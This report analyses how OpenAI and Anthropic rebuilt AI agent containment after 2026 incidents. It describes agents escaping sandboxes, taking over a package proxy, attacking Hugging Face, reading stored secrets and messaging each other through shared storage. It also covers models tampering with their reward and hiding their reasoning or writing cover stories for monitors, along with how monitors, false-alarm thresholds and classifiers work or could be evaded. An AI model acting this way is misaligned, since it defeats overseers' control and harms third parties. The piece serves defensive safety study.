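An agent that tunes training code needs to run programs, so operators can't limit it to a short list of actions. They can still cut off its network access if they install the packages and data it needs in advance. The sandbox and the scoring program would remain exposed to the agent, and the agent would lose access to other people's latest ideas, such as the method that Opus found on GitHub during the NanoGPT speedrun. Operators could avoid most of this loss by copying in new public results every day while letting no data out.

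A database search can also run on a copy of the database. Anthropic's 950 agents needed to read DNA records and combine their findings. In principle, they could do this with permission to change only a shared list of results. The list would still need monitoring, since agents could use it to send each other messages. Private or unpublished data would need separate protection, because an agent can reveal what it reads.

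Software can imitate parts of a laboratory, though nobody can copy one in this way. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes work at ARIA, a British research funding agency, on an agent called Albert that looks for hidden laws in virtual worlds. According to ARIA's *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026), Albert divides the work between separate roles. An Explorer uses the lab tools to make initial observations, a Theorist reads the records and proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, and a Director chooses which hypothesis to test next.

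The Theorist and the Director need to read the results, but they don't need to control the instruments. In a real laboratory, a person could review the chosen experiment before it runs, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues propose.

Containment also protects less in a laboratory, because an agent on a sealed network can still do harm without leaving its scope. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) warns that an agent that picks the wrong tool could set off a hazardous reaction or even an explosion.

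### What less autonomy costs

The cost of human approval depends mainly on how long each experiment takes. If an experiment takes time t and approval takes time a, approving every experiment in turn multiplies the total time by

(t + a) / t

If each approval took an hour, the recipe agent's five-minute experiments would take 13 times as long, and a night's work would shrink from about 100 experiments to seven or eight. A three-day laboratory experiment would take only 1.4% longer. Approval therefore adds proportionally the least time to slow physical experiments, where isolation helps least, and the most to fast computer experiments, which operators can usually isolate. Approval would also cause long delays in a robotic laboratory that ran thousands of small tests a day, unless people approved the tests in batches.

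There are few measurements of how much limiting autonomy reduces performance, and their results are mixed. In the speedrun contest, Opus finished slightly ahead of a rival that kept working, even though Opus made long stops to ask for direction. In Prime Intellect's later runs, however, stopping the best model after one day would have meant missing a further 9% cut in training steps.

In simulated office work, Shen and colleagues' rule-restoring software made GPT-5.5 both safer and more successful, but with Cao and colleagues' planning framework there were far fewer successes among the runs that stayed within bounds. None of these comparisons tested the same research agent on the same scientific problem with and without its tools, memory or network access, so none directly measured how much scientific ability an agent loses when it has less autonomy.

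Important results have not required full autonomy. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that a paper by Sakana's fully automated system passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop. AlphaFold has almost no autonomy but has had a far larger effect on science. The two systems were built for very different problems, and people did much of the work of making AlphaFold useful, so the comparison doesn't show that autonomy is worthless. Much of autonomy's benefit is saving people time.

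The trade-off is greatest when research needs fast experiments on something operators can't copy, such as live online services or how people respond to messages. Isolating the agent would cut it off from what it is studying, and having people approve each step would slow it down.

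## How containment has changed since the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have rebuilt much of their containment since July 2026. The old version assumed that agents give up, that separate runs share nothing, that a monitor can judge one action at a time, and that a test environment is as closed as its designers say. Those assumptions had mostly worked with weaker agents. Staff also had to learn to act on warnings, because some of the worst damage happened after an alarm.

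### Alarms that did not stop the work

OpenAI's clearest warning, the June 27 alert, came a day after agents gained administrator control of the package proxy. On-call staff let the evaluation continue, and it ran for another week until the proxy failed. On July 5, OpenAI found signs of the takeover and began blocking the routes the agents had used.

OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, about a day after the rebuilt proxy came online. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet again. Raftari argues that a developer should resume only after it has fixed the cause of a failure and a supervised attack on the repaired system has failed. OpenAI had blocked the known routes, but the tests still used persistent agents, impossible tasks and a proxy that all the runs could reach.

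The alert that ended the tests came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off. Agents read the 956 stored secrets between the alert and 17:37, when OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs.

At Anthropic, by contrast, no alarm went off. US Representative Casar's office wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The Philadelphia police called the delay over the false tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

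| Event | Began | Developer found or stopped it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package proxy | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days, despite an alert on June 27 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 9 | July 20 | 11 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July 24 | About three months |
| Break-in by the early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | By October 7 | More than two months |

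OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which used to concentrate on coding agents, to training and evaluation runs. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work. On June 27, the responders knew the alert was genuine but let the run continue, which the new rule would not allow. On July 19, staff following this timetable would have paused the runs by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

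An hour is still a long time for an agent. On July 11, a Hugging Face server disclosed its credentials, and they appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Raftari recommends comparing the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time people need to notice and stop it. If the agent is faster, the safeguard has to block the action before it takes effect. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

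### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model checks the whole trajectory so far, rather than each action separately, for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue.

In OpenAI's replay test, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gave no figures. It also said the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the original setting exactly. A replay without misbehavior may therefore not test the monitor at all. And because the tasks came from known failures, the test can't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

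OpenAI rated the misses as low severity. In one, the model started a second coding session in a less restricted mode than it needed. In another, its commands had stopped responding, so it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine. That command timed out before it did anything. The low rating in that case seems partly due to luck, since the command could have destroyed hours of work if it had run.

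Watching a whole trajectory also makes a false alarm more likely, just as repeated attempts make it more likely that an agent gets past a barrier. If one in 1,000 independent checks raises a false alarm, a session of 500 checks has a 39% chance of an unnecessary pause. At that rate, an agent that works for days would rarely finish without one.

Rare misbehaviour makes this worse. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a boundary crossing, and a monitor catches nine of them but also wrongly pauses 1% of the others. Users would see about 109 pauses, of which nine were justified. After many pointless interruptions, they may start to approve everything, as users of Claude's coding tool tended to do with permission requests. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version of its monitor conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. It hasn't published how often the monitor is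 wrong.

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what a miss would cost. Let H be the harm from a crossing, K the cost of an unnecessary stop, and L the monitor's estimate of the chance that a crossing is under way. Stopping is worth it when

L × H > (1 − L) × K

The monitor should intervene at a 1% chance of a crossing if a crossing would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and at a 20% chance if it would be only four times as bad. A developer might therefore accept constant interruptions in a security test and very few in a sealed mathematics run. Raftari proposes two thresholds, a lower one that pauses the run for independent review and a higher one that blocks the action and ends all related runs. He wants developers to set both before the test begins, when nobody is yet hoping for a result.

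Monitoring is harder during training, because the model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. If a classifier blocks every attempt to break containment that it detects, only undetected attempts can earn a reward, and the model may learn to evade detection. Anthropic says it modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive, but it doesn't explain how.

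### From one barrier to several

Anthropic admits its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more than one layer, but agents got around its network controls through the proxy. Both companies now plan for the failure of any one barrier.

OpenAI runs high-risk code in virtual machines and restricts network access in two places, at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines around it. It has also tried to make these limits impossible to change from inside, because in July agents altered parts of the network that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI's goal is to leave almost no way out, even for an agent that controls an entire cluster.

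Extra barriers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If three independent barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three fail together one time in a million. But if an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over a service that all three depend on, such as the system that stores their passwords, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth barrier that uses the same service would hardly reduce that chance.

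OpenAI had a dependency of this kind. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Raftari therefore wants the monitors, the logs and the means of stopping a run to use accounts and machines that the agent can't reach. He also suggests rating a system's overall security by its weakest layer, so that a developer can't make up for one bad control with several good ones.

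A company can also improve its security but miss an area that needs it. In April, three months before its July disclosure, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and tightened the isolation of its workloads. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies, such as the tests with the open internet connection.

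### Watching what runs share

It is hard to remove a message channel by closing one route at a time. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials that had let agents write to the proxy, but within two days the agents had found another way to leave messages there. On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had been using for messages. It then cut the research environment off from the proxy and eventually removed the proxy from the environment completely.

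Research code still needs packages, so the proxy needs a replacement. Raftari says developers should treat any storage that several runs can write to as if they had deliberately built a messaging system. In practice, this means giving each run its own credentials and storage, and having a monitor compare runs. Individual credentials also help investigators, who can't easily tell which agent did what when 1,200 of them use the same password.

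OpenAI is making unauthorised coordination between runs a trigger for escalation. It also plans to train its models to better resist messages that arrive through unofficial channels, which might have helped when one agent took another's "GO" as permission. It is building a way to stop every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, because stopping a single agent achieves little if others have already copied its notes.

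Nobody has published a test of how well these measures work. Raftari proposes giving similar groups of agents either shared or separate credentials and storage, then counting how often a technique spreads from one run to another. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run in a simulated network, and it would also show how much useful collaboration the separation prevents.

### Checking that a test is sealed

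Before July, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access without making sure this was true. It now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is told to stop and report if it gets out.

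Such a trial has to be long to be useful. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a trial with twenty agents will probably miss a flaw that only one agent in a thousand would find. Anthropic recommends lengthy testing for this reason. It has also started having its own unreleased models attack the virtual machines that are meant to contain them.

Raftari thinks checking the environment before a run isn't enough, because connections, passwords and services can change while an agent is working. He wants the environment measured throughout the run, with a separate control that blocks any action outside the scope even if someone has left the network open by mistake. OpenAI similarly warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap, and is building tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly.

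Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations. Among runs inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, but the statement becomes false, and an agent that believes it may mistake the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic also asks testers to name the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

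### A way to report an impossible task

A broken task used to waste only some computing time, because the agent soon gave up. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution in principle. This will catch many but not all broken tasks. When Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or allowing cheating. OpenAI says it can't ensure that every training problem is solvable as intended, because of the scale of its training and the faults in its infrastructure.

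Agents therefore need a legitimate way out of the tasks that slip through. Raftari wants the software around the agent to offer explicit options to report a blockage, ask for review or end the run. He also wants repeated failure to lead to a review even if the agent doesn't ask for one. He predicts that such exits would reduce probing on unsolved tasks without much effect on solvable ones. Anthropic's replays, in which the research model reliably used an exit offered early, support the prediction about probing, but the predicted effect on solvable tasks is untested.

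The reward for reporting a task as impossible is hard to set. Suppose a solution scores 1 and a report scores 0.2. An agent that maximizes its expected score should report the task as soon as its chance of success falls below 20%, and on a famous open problem it would do so immediately. If the report scores 0, the agent loses nothing by continuing to search, including in places it shouldn't. A developer could reward the report only when the task is impossible, but nobody knows whether an unsolved research question can be answered.

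For research, it may be better if the exit pauses the work and lets a person decide what to do next. If the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had used such an exit, the right decision would probably have been to give it more time. The agent missing a protein file needed someone to give it the file. A person reading the report can tell these cases apart more easily than a scoring rule can.

### What the restrictions cost

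Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, it wrote a week later. It then paused outside evaluations of unreleased models until its partners could adopt the new practices. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most were running again by the end of August, but some still needed manual review or a better classifier.

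The milder cases in October led to a broader restriction. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this decision. Evaluators can still use saved copies of web pages, which are good enough for testing whether a model can find a fact. They are less suited to testing how it handles a login, a changing page or a form that somebody will read, which are the situations in which Claude went wrong.

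Testing a model without internet access may make it look less dangerous than it is. AISI had given agents access because human attackers have it. Developers can build an imitation of the internet for tests, but agents already tend to assume that real systems are imitations, and more practice with fake ones might strengthen that tendency.

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack and locked away their weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On July 29 it found one more version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI gave up a lot by doing this, because its most capable systems do research, but it hasn't said which projects this delayed.

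There is a good reason to lock a model away rather than delete it. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its origins. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. The inquiry would check, among other things, whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. This work requires keeping the model, but as long as it exists, someone could steal it or start it again.

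The published accounts don't show how much these measures have held back research overall. The pauses were short by the standards of most sciences. False alarms, missing web access and human reviews could hold it back more over time, because they slow every project for as long as they last.

### Whether better security is enough

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She wants developers, researchers and governments to set minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat, and to enforce the rules uniformly.

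Anthropic has some evidence that motives matter. It deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked imaginary companies and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The comparison isn't perfect, since the misbehaving version also had more training, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. Still, it is about as close as anyone has come to changing only the training. It gives Cotra good reason to want developers to fix their training as well as their sandboxes.

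Verma, who writes for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, worries instead that AI companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what their models can do, even though the companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents. The new monitors address this problem if they work on models more capable than the ones their designers had in mind.

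In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a cover story for their monitors. This would weaken one of OpenAI's main new safeguards, because its plans depend heavily on reading agents' reasoning. Raftari had already advised monitors to judge what an agent does and changes, and to treat its reasoning as an additional clue.

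The report is hard to assess because its sources are anonymous and it doesn't specify a test, model or failure rate. "Contain" may also mean several things here, from keeping an agent in a sandbox to stopping it from deceiving its users. But the sources include people with direct knowledge, and the claim is consistent with what both companies have published about weaker models. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

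Security is useful even if developers never permanently win the battle Cotra describes. A barrier that holds for six months gives a developer six months to improve the model's training, and it limits the damage when that training fails. The developer still has to keep checking the barrier, because each new model may find a way through that the last one missed.

### Why keeping a model internal does not solve the problem

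According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. This would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers. The models would also be easier to monitor because they would run in fewer places.

It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The early version of Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's internal research model were also unreleased when they broke into other people's systems. Containment has to work before a developer decides whether to release a model, because the developer has to run the model to train and test it.

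Companies also use their internal models for their own work. In its April risk update, Anthropic wrote that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks, although only certain customers had access to it. Anthropic also considered the risk that a model might alter the results of AI safety research. An agent inside a developer is close to the code, training data and security systems for the next model, so if it crosses a boundary, it could do more lasting harm than an agent that does so on a customer's laptop.

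Keeping a model internal also makes its faults harder to find, because the developer doesn't get complaints from the thousands of people who would use a public model. The developer has to find the faults itself, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to do so.

Some people Mills spoke to favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and release products based on the models' work, such as protein designs or proofs. The models would still need tools, memory and long runs to do this work, and developers would have a commercial reason to run them more.

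An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. It has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI plans to test alignment throughout a model's development, including in models it uses only internally or to train other models.
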